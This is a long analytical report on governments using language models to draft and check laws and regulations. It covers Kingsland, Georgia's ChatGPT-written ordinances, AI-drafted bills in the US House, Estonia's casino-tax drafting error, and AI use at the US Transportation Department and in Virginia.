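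Some flexibility might have been sensible, because cooling without evaporation generally uses more electricity, especially in hot weather. But a council should decide whether to save water if that means using more electricity from the grid, and who may grant exceptions. Spell may have requested the exception or ChatGPT may have added it, but DeKalb's draft contains nothing similar.

The reference to a Heavy Industrial district probably did little harm, since Kingsland has no such district and the rule therefore has no effect. But it suggests that nobody carefully compared the text with Kingsland's zoning code before the vote.

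### The missing hearing

Eleven days after the vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey sought to rezone nearly 700 acres beside Interstate 95 for an industrial park that could include data centres. City staff had met the developers twice and considered the site desirable, according to The Current's *Kingsland tree farms may sprout data center* (2026). The ordinance probably did not lead to Tovey's plan, because Spell had heard about a possible data centre before he wrote the prompt, but it may still have helped. A forecast should mention that a law restricting data centres also shows developers where they may build and on what conditions.

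In April 2026, Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell that the council had skipped the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Spell asked ChatGPT to reword his reply to her "without sound[ing] like we broke the law". He later told Hsieh that the city might not have needed a hearing, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code.

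DeKalb's draft was explicitly an amendment to a zoning code, as its title and first operative clauses show. Spell asked ChatGPT for "a new ordinance", and Kingsland ended up with a separate law on the same subject. The rewriting may have made it harder for officials to recognise that they were making a zoning decision. Spell could have asked ChatGPT which procedures the ordinance had to follow, and a lawyer would probably have raised the matter without being asked.

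On 4 May Tovey withdrew his request. The same day the city published an apology, also drafted by ChatGPT, for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and admitted that it had to work out how the ordinance fitted its zoning rules. On 11 May the council repealed the ordinance 4–0 and suspended data centre applications for 365 days. The ordinance lasted nine weeks, too short to show whether its limits on noise and water worked.

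### What human review covered

When Hsieh showed Spell evidence that ChatGPT had written entire ordinances, Spell replied, "It may look that way, but every single ordinance does get human review." The transcripts cannot disprove this because they record what Spell typed, and he or his staff may have read drafts on paper or discussed them in meetings. Review may have taken longer than a three-minute chatbot session, and no published figure shows how long anyone spent reading.

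Another Kingsland ordinance shows how little such a review can catch. In October 2025 Spell sent ChatGPT a one-sentence request for an ordinance on backflow, which is water running from a building's pipes back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered a fuller version, then a resolution setting fees, then a guide for staff and customers. Spell said yes each time, and the session took three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word.

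Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, told Hsieh that he had read the ordinance before the vote. But he did not recognise its $50 inspection fee, and he said the annual $25 fee for registering each device was a mistake, because owners were supposed to pay it only once. Over ten years, an owner would pay $250 for each device instead of $25. Some owners might avoid registering their devices, which would make it harder for the city to protect its water. Gaddy may have read the ordinance as he said, since the offer to set fees concerned a companion resolution, which he might not have read.

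Spell could not always explain the details either. One ordinance required small houses to stand at least 500 feet from existing single-family developments, and he could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. When Hsieh asked the reason for a decision in a resolution that suspended apartment construction, Spell told him to ask GPT. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use a model's output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

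The council probably had even less information than Spell. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) says nobody disclosed ChatGPT's role to the council before it voted. That page summarises Hsieh's article and is not separate evidence, but its claim is consistent with one council member not knowing who had written the data centre ordinance.

Checking a draft for accuracy would not have solved the problem. Centralia, Missouri, now requires city staff to verify any AI-generated content, according to KBIA's *'An extra layer of protection'* (2026). This is a sensible defence against invented facts and citations. But there is no correct inspection fee for Kingsland to look up, so a reviewer who checks only for false statements has no reason to question the $50 fee. The reviewer also has to ask who chose the amount and why.

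Spell could have asked ChatGPT to list every number, power and penalty that was not in his instructions or in DeKalb's draft. The list might have missed some, but it would have been much shorter than the ordinance, and Gaddy could have quickly corrected the registration fee. The council could also have refused to vote on any fee that no staff member could explain.

### Copying without a lawyer

Spell's best defence is that small governments copied laws long before chatbots existed. A file from Howell Township, in Michigan, also reproduces DeKalb's draft rules, so governments have reused the text without any obvious need for a language model. In Kingsland, Spell often does work that an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer would do elsewhere. He told Hsieh that ChatGPT gave him time to get out of the office and help manage construction projects.

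Commissioners in Fulton County, which borders DeKalb, had a similar argument. Dana Barrett accused colleagues of using AI to write four resolutions, based on a program that supposedly detects machine-written text. "We didn't elect the AI," she said. Marvin Arrington Jr., who had introduced three of the resolutions, did not confirm or deny using AI. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports his reply that officials already use staff, attorneys and legislative templates, and that technology does not cast votes. Both wanted the county to adopt guidelines.

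Arrington is right that using someone else's text does not make a law illegitimate. Without ChatGPT, Kingsland might have had a clerk replace "DeKalb County" with "City of Kingsland", or had no rules when a developer arrived. The clerk could easily have left in the Heavy Industrial district, since it was in the source. DeKalb's draft also mentions rapid transit stops, and a model can delete those references in seconds if they are irrelevant.

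A clerk copying a law by hand probably would not have given the city manager a new power over cooling systems. Hand copying usually reproduces the source's choices, good or bad, and a reader can find them by comparing the two documents. A model's rewrite can mix copied rules with new ones in the same confident style. A template from a professional association also has authors who can answer questions and warn users when they find a fault.

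Cities without a lawyer have a reason to use a model, but they also have a harder time finding its errors. They could reduce the risk by giving the model their own zoning code along with the borrowed text, and by paying for an hour of legal advice on the few clauses that differ from the source. Larger legislatures can send their bills to professional drafters, although this has also caused problems, as the next case shows.

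### When many cities use the same models

More than 40% of US public employees used AI tools for work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to figures that Hsieh cites. If many of them ask the same few models for ordinances, their cities could end up with similar clauses without coordinating. Lael Keiser, a professor of public affairs at the University of Missouri, told KBIA that individuals' mistakes usually stay isolated, but an AI model's mistake can quickly affect many people. She was talking about models designed for particular city functions, but the same applies to drafting.

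Suppose 100 cities each have a 5% chance of adopting a fee clause with a serious loophole. If their errors are independent, about five will adopt one, and the chance that ten or more will is below 3%. If they all use the same clause, there is a 95% chance that none will have a loophole and a 5% chance that all 100 will have the same one. The average is five in both cases, but if the shared clause has a loophole, a company that discovers it in one city can use it in all the others.

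Uniformity would also make it harder to learn what the laws do. In San Francisco, economists could measure the effect of rent control because some small buildings were exempt. If every city required the same distance between data centres and homes, nobody could compare the effects of 500 feet and 750 feet.

Shared wording would also have benefits. A builder who works in twenty cities would have fewer rules to learn, and when a court clarified a clause in one city, the others would know how to read theirs. A fault would also be easier to correct everywhere if someone recorded which cities had used the clause. Cities that adopt a published model ordinance can find out when its publisher revises it, but those that obtained the same wording from separate private chats may not know that they share it.

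So far this is more a plausible risk than an established effect. The same prompt can produce different clauses, and Kingsland's rules on generator tests differ from those in the document Spell supplied, or at least from the version dated three weeks earlier. The rules that Kingsland and DeKalb clearly share came from copying. To measure the model's own influence, researchers could collect ordinances on one subject from many cities, written before and after officials began to use chatbots, and compare the clauses that have no common source.

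### Whose intention a court should look for

Suppose a property owner in Kingsland pays the $25 registration fee once and refuses to pay it again in the second year. The ordinance makes the fee annual, but the water superintendent says owners were supposed to pay it only once. A judge who follows the ordinary meaning of the words would make the owner pay, while one who asks what the lawmakers intended would find the case harder to decide.

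The council members voted for the fee, but they may never have thought about how often owners should pay it. Spell accepted an offer to draft a fee resolution, which does not show that he had an opinion about the frequency. Gaddy had one, but he is not a legislator. ChatGPT chose the words, and Rabanos and Spaić argue that it generates legal text without intending anything. Someone looking for the intention behind the word "annual" might therefore find none, or find that the only official with a clear view wanted something else.

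This is awkward for theories that make intention essential to law. Rabanos and Spaić start from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose view they reconstruct as saying that an authority issues directives and intends people to treat them as a special kind of reason for acting. Many theorists also regard a legal text as an artefact that carries its author's intention, so interpreting the law means recovering what the author meant.

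One answer is that the council became the author when it voted. Legislators have always passed texts written by staff, interns and lobbyists without reading every line, and courts still treat the result as the legislature's work. The council's general intention to enact the document would then be enough to make the annual fee valid. It would not settle what an ambiguous clause means, because a council that intended only to pass "the backflow package" had no intention about the details. When a person drafts a clause, someone may at least remember or have recorded the reason for its wording.

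Rabanos and Spaić would instead drop the requirement, citing ChatGPT's ability to produce legal text as a reason. Legal theory already accepts unintended law in the case of custom, which can become law through the behaviour of many people who never intended to make law. The comparison is limited because people who follow a custom have tried it and found that they can live with it, whereas nobody had lived with Kingsland's registration fee before it became law.

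Judges who look for a law's purpose may be misled when a language model wrote the stated reasons for it. In the Maine dairy case, the court considered purpose and legislative history before it ruled for the drivers. ChatGPT wrote the preamble to Kingsland's data centre ordinance and the justification for Porto Alegre's law. The study of Romanian laws found that models can produce plausible reasons from general templates, so a judge could read a clear statement of purpose that no legislator had in mind. Kingsland's council did vote for the preamble, which gives a judge some reason to rely on it, but the preamble is poor evidence of why the members voted as they did.

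The history of the borrowed text would not help much either. When a legislature copies another state's statute, American courts sometimes assume that it also accepts how that state's courts have interpreted the statute. DeKalb's rules never became law, so no court has interpreted them.

In most disputes, it is sensible to treat a clause as law because the council voted for it, and to read its words as an ordinary resident would. This protects people who relied on the published text, but residents also pay for a mistake until the council amends the law. In Kingsland, that would be $25 a year for each device. If the council's papers had included a short note on who proposed the fee, how often owners would pay it and why, Gaddy would have had a chance to correct it before the vote.

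## Drafting errors in the US House and in Estonia

Unlike Kingsland, the US House of Representatives has an office of specialist lawyers who write and check bills. In August 2026, Politico reported that chatbot-written bills were making those lawyers' work harder. In December 2025, Estonia's parliament passed a gambling law with a mistake that freed online casinos from tax. People made that mistake without any reported help from AI, and a model might have caught it if they had used one to check the bill.

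### The lawyers who repair the drafts

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts bills and amendments for members and committees. Its head reported in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) that the office prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments.

Politico's Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that one of his sources, an anonymous person who has advised the office on AI, claimed it now spends longer repairing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them from scratch. Four congressional staffers, whom Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* also describes as anonymous, told Politico that AI use was becoming routine in the House. Gizmodo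 adds that, according to one source, people and organisations outside Congress also use Claude or ChatGPT to write legislative text.

Burke declined to comment for Politico's article, but he had already testified on the matter at the House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) on 17 March. He said that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" and that text from outside the office, whether a person or a computer produced it, often takes significantly longer to review and revise.

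Burke's point makes the anonymous claim plausible even if chatbots write no worse than lobbyists do. A lawyer who starts from instructions knows what the client has decided and can ask about the rest. When the client sends a finished clause instead, the lawyer first has to work out which details the client chose and which came with the text, and this gets harder the better the clause reads.

Nobody appears to have published these hours, but the office could measure them. It could collect fifty requests that come with both a policy memo and a chatbot draft, randomly choose which one the lawyer receives, and record the time spent and the later corrections. The result would depend on the model and the material staff gave it. A free chatbot without the current statute in its prompt is likely to do worse than a stronger model that has it.

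### How much of the workload comes from AI

To illustrate the problem, several news reports cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. That figure is accurate but covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025. The Next Web found a much smaller rise in Burke's later testimony, which covers 13 months. Subtracting the 60-day count from the 13-month count gives the last row of the table, assuming the office counted requests the same way both times.

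| Requests to the office | Congress of 2023–24 | Congress of 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| First 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |
| From day 61 to the end of month 13 | 18,708 | 17,616 | −5.8% |

The office therefore received fewer requests after the first 60 days than in the previous Congress. Members seem to have sent many of their requests earlier, which would strain the office in the spring but is little evidence about the effect of chatbots. The longer-term rise in bills also started too early for AI to explain it. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–22 Congress, an increase of 49%, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only a few weeks before the 2021–22 Congress ended.

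AI could still add work without adding requests. If a bill takes ten hours to write from scratch, a chatbot's draft takes twelve to repair, and a fifth of all requests arrive as chatbot drafts, the office's total work grows by 4%, which a count of requests would not show.

The average experience of the office's attorneys has also fallen, from 15.5 years in 2018, when there were 47 of them, to 12.1 years in April 2025, when there were 73. Their combined experience grew by about a fifth, but the number of bills introduced grew by 43% between the 2017–18 and 2023–24 Congresses. By March 2026 there were 78 attorneys, and 58% of them had less than ten years of service. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", because the lawyers who know a field best must also train the newcomers in it. Those lawyers are presumably also the most likely to notice a subtle fault in a chatbot's draft.

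One of the office's remedies may let such faults through. By April 2025 it had set up a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. This gives the lawyers more time for other clients, and Burke did not present it as a response to AI. But a staffer with a chatbot draft and a deadline has an obvious reason to choose it. The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian account of the Politico story, mentions a similar worry that delays may lead members to introduce chatbot-written bills without involving the lawyers.

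None of this shows that chatbot errors have reached enacted law. Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be written entirely by AI. That does not rule out bills written partly by AI, and staff have little reason to disclose using it. One staffer told Politico that using AI still feels taboo. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna drew criticism for an amendment summary generated with Claude. She said that she had not used AI for the amendment itself and that most staff use it. McQue notes that no regulations limit the use of AI to write laws, so Luna was not required to say either.

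### How one wrong word changes a law

Politico's sources described errors in citations, definitions and the choice of legal instrument. These errors differ in how easily a reader or a program can find them.

Citations matter because many US bills are lists of edits to existing statutes. For example, a bill might try to extend a farm subsidy by changing "2026" to "2030" in subsection (b) of an Act. If the subsidy's end date is actually in subsection (d), and (b) contains no date, the edit does nothing. If (b) contains the end date of a temporary fee, Congress has extended the fee and let the subsidy lapse. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, told Politico that wrong references would introduce "thousands of bugs into our legal system".

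Software can find some of these drafting errors. The House already has the Comparative Print Suite, a program that shows how a bill would change the US Code, the collected federal statutes. It returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence, so it should return one if subsection (b) contains no date. It would place the fee change correctly and display it, but a person would still have to notice that farmers had asked for something else.

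Faulty definitions are harder to find because the text looks correct. An anonymous person who works with the office gave Politico the example of a bill that defines a "state" as one of the 50 states. A federal programme that pays grants to states would then pay nothing to Washington DC, which has roughly 700,000 residents, or to tribal nations. The definition is accurate in ordinary English and might be deliberate, so a reviewer has to work out who is excluded and ask the sponsor whether that was intended.

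Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, gave the example of money that could be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". A credit reduces the tax owed. A deduction reduces taxable income, and an exclusion leaves a certain kind of income out of the calculation from the start. A grant is a payment from an agency.

For somebody in the 22% tax bracket, a $1,000 credit is worth $1,000 and a $1,000 deduction is worth $220. The table adds a low earner who owes $300 at a rate of 10%, and a high earner in the 37% bracket. Its figures apply if everybody may claim the deduction and the $1,000 does not move anyone into a different bracket. A refundable credit is one that the government pays out even if it exceeds the tax owed.

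| What the bill gives | Low earner (10%, owes $300) | Middle earner (22%) | High earner (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 deduction | $100 | $220 | $370 |
| $1,000 credit, not refundable | $300 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 credit, refundable | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 grant, taxed as income | $900 | $780 | $630 |

The form of a tax benefit affects both who gains most and how much the government spends. A deduction gives most to the rich, while a taxable grant gives most to the poor. If a million people in the 22% band each claimed $1,000, a credit would cost the government $1 billion and a deduction $220 million.

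The choice between a credit and a deduction also affects how people respond. Suppose the bill is meant to encourage middle earners to buy a $5,000 heating system. The credit cuts the price by 20% and the deduction by 4.4%. If sales rise by about 1% for each 1% off the price, the credit produces more than four times as many additional sales. An otherwise excellent forecast of the bill's effects would be badly wrong if the forecaster assumed a credit but the bill's text used the word "deduction".

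Ballou predicted that AI "is going to miss those nuances". Today's models can easily explain the difference between a credit and a deduction, so a lack of knowledge is probably not the main cause of such errors. A staffer who asks for "$1,000 in tax relief for families" has not chosen between the two, and the model picks one to finish the clause without flagging the choice. A good human drafter would ask which one the staffer meant.

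Congress had weakened the habit of settling policy before drafting text long before chatbots arrived. According to TaxProf Blog, Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, waited until members had agreed on a concept, then grilled their staff about its ramifications and other ways of achieving it. He and a colleague wrote the statutory language only after that. In the mid-1990s the House's tax committee began to require actual text before it discussed a bill, so policy and wording developed side by side. With a chatbot, Congress can have the text before anybody has thought about the policy.

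TaxProf Blog suggests, more hopefully, that a model could take over part of Hussey's job by generating questions for the staff. That seems right, and it would be easy to try. A model can generate questions such as whether a family that owes no tax should receive the money. The staff would still have to answer, however, and some may no longer know how. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* reports a concern that staff who let a chatbot draft do not learn the issue as deeply as they used to.

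### Estonia's untaxed casinos

Estonia taxed remote gambling, which includes online casinos, at 6%. In December 2025 its parliament, the Riigikogu, voted to lower the rate by half a percentage point a year until it reached 4% in 2029. Tanel Tein, the member who led the bill, hoped that a lower tax would attract foreign operators and let Estonia compete with Malta, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonian gambling tax cut passed by parliament*.

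The tax was supposed to cover both games of skill and games of chance, such as those in online casinos, but for 2026 the new law imposed it only on games of skill. Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* reports that the provisions for later years did include games of chance. The law therefore suspended the gambling tax on online casinos for one year.

Tein told ERR News in *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* that a Finance Ministry comment in September 2025 unnecessarily added the term "skill games", which narrowed the tax. He said a correction in November removed the term, but the version for the second reading restored it, and the Riigikogu passed that version.

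Tein blamed ministry officials. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed the legislators, since the bill came from parliament and he had opposed it. Ligi also said the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval, which made such a mistake more likely. An adviser in the Riigikogu's administration lost her job over the mistake, and in SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026) she called it "terrible" but said she would take her dismissal to court.

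The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Riigikogu corrected it in February. SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) put the amount at risk at about €4 million, which was meant for social programmes, sport and culture. The state expected about €27 million from remote gambling tax in 2026, so that is a little under two months' revenue. Some operators offered to keep paying in the meantime, but the Finance Ministry said it could not legally treat voluntary payments as tax.

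SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026) credits Aivar Kokk, an opposition member of the parliament's finance committee, with discovering the error, as does SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026). These reports from the time don't mention AI, so they don't support another version of the story, in which a citizen's AI tool found the error. Someone with a chatbot may have tipped Kokk off, but without better evidence the case cannot count as a success for machine checking.

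The mistake also received more attention than the larger question of whether the tax cut itself would reduce revenue. The Finance Ministry expected the cut, even if worded correctly, to reduce receipts by €6 million in 2026, rising to €13 million in 2029. The total over the four years would be €37 million, about nine times the cost of the drafting error. Tein expected new operators to more than make up the lost revenue. For a 4% tax to raise as much as a 6% tax, the amount taxed has to grow by half.

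In June the ministry confirmed that no new online casinos had entered the market since the Riigikogu approved the policy (SBC News, 2026). Tein may still be right, since half a year is a short time to set up a casino. Perfect proofreading would have saved Estonia €4 million but would not have addressed the other €37 million.

### Models as checkers

A model could have found the Estonian error by comparing the provision for 2026 with those for later years and flagging that only one of them left out games of chance. It could also have compared the second-reading version with the November one and flagged that a deleted term had returned. Ordinary document-comparison software would have shown the returned term too, but among all the other changes and with no indication that this one would cost millions.

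The most useful instruction would probably have been one about the law's consequences, such as "List everything that is taxed this year and would not be taxed next year." An official can carry it out only by applying the law to actual businesses, which proofreaders do not normally do. It also works on texts with no visible error. A similar instruction would reveal that Washington DC gets no grant.

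A language model is better suited to checking bills than to writing them, because its mistakes do less harm. A lawyer can dismiss a wrongly flagged clause in a few minutes, but a bad clause written by the model becomes law if no one notices it. Suppose a model checking bills raises ten false alarms per bill, and each takes a lawyer five minutes to dismiss, or fifty minutes in total. If the model also catches one error as costly as Estonia's in every thousand bills, it saves an average of €4,000 per bill, far more than the cost of fifty minutes of a lawyer's time.

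This advantage shrinks when the same model both drafts and checks the text. A model that tends to interpret "state" as one of the 50 states is likely to write the definition that way and then approve it. Two different models may share this tendency because developers train them on much of the same text. Having a human check a model's draft, or a model check a human's, combines readers who tend to overlook different things.

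Machine summaries are a less reliable form of checking, though legislators who lack time to read a bill may rely on them. The Congressional Research Service, which analyses policy for Congress, tested 3,000 AI-generated bill summaries and found that fewer than 3% met its accuracy standards, according to Legis1. Those standards are presumably strict, so the rest would not necessarily have misled anyone badly, and newer models may do better. But at a hearing in June 2026 the service's director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" and would rather members came to her staff. A summary can also leave out the one word that matters. Any reasonable summary of the Estonian law would have done so, because it would have said only that the law lowered the tax on remote gambling.

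The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, has used an AI tool to write and check legislation. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the group built it to generate legislation that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule. That rule applies to budget bills that need only a simple majority instead of 60 votes, and it requires each provision to affect the budget. The task suits a model because the rule is written down, past rulings exist, and the Senate soon shows whether the tool was right, although a provision that complies may still be bad policy.

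National drafting offices have mostly avoided using models to write binding text. British officials use them to check and critique drafts, New Zealand's office has tested them on explanatory notes, and the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has developed a set of tools called Ulysses, whose functions include searching for earlier bills that resemble a new drafting request. This is much more cautious than the Porto Alegre councillor's approach in the same country. In all four national cases, a specialist still reviews the model's output before it affects the law.

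The British rule that a lead human drafter remains responsible for the text is sensible, but Estonia shows its limits. A person was responsible there too, and although she lost her job, the money was still missing. Responsibility prevents errors only if the drafter has enough time and the right tools to find them. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that in Washington, members and interest groups can write with AI while the legislative counsel cannot use commercial AI. Burke testified in March that the office had already organised a group of staff to evaluate Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, for work such as legal research.

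### Looking for loopholes

Unlike a drafting error, where the text fails to express what its makers meant, a loophole can exist in a text that expresses their intent exactly. San Francisco's legislators intended to exempt small buildings with a resident owner, and investors used the exemption by selling a share of the building to a resident. To find such a loophole in advance, a checker has to read the law as someone who wants to avoid it would.

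*Shelter Check* (2022), by Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, proposed using AI to search tax law for combinations of lawful steps that reduce a taxpayer's taxes in ways the legislature never intended. Congress could run the search on a bill and close the gaps before passing it, instead of waiting years for the tax authority to discover them in people's returns. The paper did not report a working system.

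The search should soon find that a shop could stay under the turnover limit in the invented fizzy-drink clause by selling through a separate business. The drafter could then count connected businesses together. This forecasts only part of a secondary effect, because the search shows that the trick is legal and profitable but not how many shops would use it. A drafter who closes every gap, regardless of how many people would use it, will end up with a very long clause.

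Tax advisers could use the same tool. The legislature can search a bill before anyone can exploit it, but it loses that advantage if the final text appears the night before the vote. Advisers also have longer to look, and they need to find only one gap that the legislature missed.

### More detailed laws and smaller favours

In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argue that AI could let legislatures write more of the detail of laws themselves. They say lawmakers often leave the details to government agencies because they lack the time and expertise. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A vague law now gives more power to the courts, so Congress has a stronger reason to be specific. A model could supply the detail with little effort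 from lawmakers, and elected members would then vote on matters that officials or judges now decide.

Their argument is good as it applies to writing the law. The effects of a law are also easier to forecast when it states its own exemptions and deadlines than when it tells an agency to choose them later. But members would have to understand these details to decide them meaningfully. Otherwise the power to decide them passes from an agency, which can at least explain its choice, to a model and whoever typed the prompt.

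More detailed laws also have more places for errors. Ten clauses can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred clauses in 4,950. The Estonian law set out the tax year by year, and the mistake affected a single year, where it was perhaps easier to overlook than in one permanent rule. Models can help check all those pairs, so longer laws need not contain more mistakes, but they do require more checking, and the House's lawyers are already short of time for it.

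Sanders and Schneier had themselves warned earlier, in *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), that lobbyists could use AI to design what the political scientist Amy McKay calls microlegislation, small changes to a bill that quietly benefit a narrow interest. A changed date or an added phrase may be worth millions to one company but look like a minor correction to everyone else.

If a change in the law would be worth $5 million to a company and has a one in a thousand chance of passing, pursuing it is worth $5,000 on average. The company won't bother if lawyers charge $10,000 to find the opportunity and draft the words. If a model does the same work for $50, the company should try, along with a hundred similar changes. Lobbyists can also buy software that helps them choose which bills to try to add a sentence to. FiscalNote, a company with many government clients, sells a product that assists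 with drafting and forecasts whether bills will pass. Those forecasts don't predict what effects the added sentence would have.

Such changes are already hard to notice in large bills. Burke's 2025 statement describes the annual defence bill, which left committee with 1,008 pages. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, and the House agreed to 338, which brought the bill to 1,484 pages. One person spending ten minutes on each of 1,387 amendments would need nearly six working weeks to read them.

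Lobbyists wrote amendments long before chatbots existed, and they still need a member of Congress to introduce them. AI mainly increases the number they can write, and it can also help reviewers keep up. The legislative counsel could have a model go through all 1,387 amendments and list, for each, which companies would gain and whether the stated purpose explains the wording. The model would miss some suspicious amendments and flag some harmless ones, so lawyers would have to check the results. But they would be checking a list of suspicious sentences, and could ask each sponsor where the sentence came from.

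## Regulations drafted or cut with AI in US transportation and in Virginia

US agencies write regulations, also called rules, under powers that Congress gives them. Rules are a harder test for a language model than bills, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency can't explain its reasoning. Estonia's parliament could pass its gambling tax without having to justify it to a judge in this way.

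### What an agency has to explain

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the basic duties of agencies that make rules (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). An agency must generally publish a proposal explaining what it intends to do, take public comments, and then issue a final rule with a detailed legal and policy justification. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages. If someone sues, a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and judges often check the agency's explanation for factual and logical errors. For the most important rules, presidential orders also require agencies to weigh costs against benefits, and a White House office reviews the result.

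The same duties make existing rules harder to repeal. Government Executive (2025) reports that officials generally have to write a new regulation to overturn an old one, which typically takes a year.

In principle, then, agencies already have to produce part of the forecast that San Francisco's voters lacked in 1994. The comments can help agencies predict secondary effects, because people affected by a rule can describe how they would react to it. A haulage company might write that it would switch to smaller lorries to avoid a new safety standard, and an agency that ignored such a point, if it were serious, would risk losing in court.

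A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that agencies often essentially finish a rule before they take comments, and then write their replies to withstand lawsuits. It also argues that interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for those lawsuits.

### The Transportation Department's plan

In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. The things the department regulates include aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. ProPublica relied on departmental records and interviews with six employees, who remained anonymous because they were not authorised to speak.

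More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords into Gemini, and got what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens the public procedure. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. Another remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into the preambles of such documents "word salad". Agencies give their reasons in the preamble, so a judge is likely to take it more seriously than the presenter did.

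At a meeting in January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, set a target of 30 days to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. According to the meeting notes, he also told colleagues that the department wanted "good enough" rules and did not need perfect or even very good ones.

Faster writing alone cannot get a draft ready in 30 days, because writing is only part of the work. If writing took two months of a year-long rulemaking and Gemini did 90% of the writing, the process would still take about ten months. To meet the 30-day target, the department would also have to shorten the time its staff spend gathering evidence and arguing about what the rule should do.

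Zerzan's "good enough" standard is defensible for some rules, such as a correction to an address, but a rule on how often gas pipelines must be inspected should meet a higher one. Some employees objected that mistakes could cause injuries and deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write the rules. Senior staff can correct poor drafts, but the department has fewer people to do that, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

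The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

The department has since adopted a broader AI policy, dated 26 August, that requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). This is a useful safeguard, but a proposed rule may not count as a final action document, and Gemini would do much of its work at that stage. The policy also includes a general requirement for human oversight throughout. Its effective date still reads "JULY XX, 2026", which suggests that human review can miss errors.

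ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. Nobody seems to have publicly identified a published rule as drafted by Gemini. That is weak evidence that none exists, because no US law requires agencies to disclose their use of AI in writing rules.

### How Virginia and Ohio counted their cuts

Virginia has used AI to look for rules to shorten or remove. On 11 July 2025, Governor Glenn Youngkin announced an order for a pilot project in which an AI tool would scan all of the state's regulations and guidance documents. According to the press release, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51 Launching First-in-the-Nation Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), the tool would flag contradictions with statutes, redundant rules and wording that agencies could simplify.

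Reeve Bull, who ran Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management, said in Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to 'supercharge' streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025) that the tool can also compare the state's rules with those of other states and produce a "heat map" of the differences. Agency staff would still decide what to change. Bull did not name the tool, but McQue identifies it as the product of Vulcan Technologies, a company founded in 2025, and says the goal is to cut regulation by one-third. In a comment under her article, Vulcan's chief executive complained that it wrongly described two other organisations as clients, but he did not dispute what she wrote about Virginia.

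Virginia had made most of its cuts before the order. By then agencies had "streamlined" 26.8% of the requirements in their regulations, so the AI pilot would need to add 6.5 percentage points to reach a goal of one-third. Agencies had also removed 47.9% of the words in their guidance documents. State officials put the savings at more than $1.2 billion a year and said changes to the building code had cut the cost of building a new house by $24,000. These savings came before the AI tool, so they are not evidence that it works.

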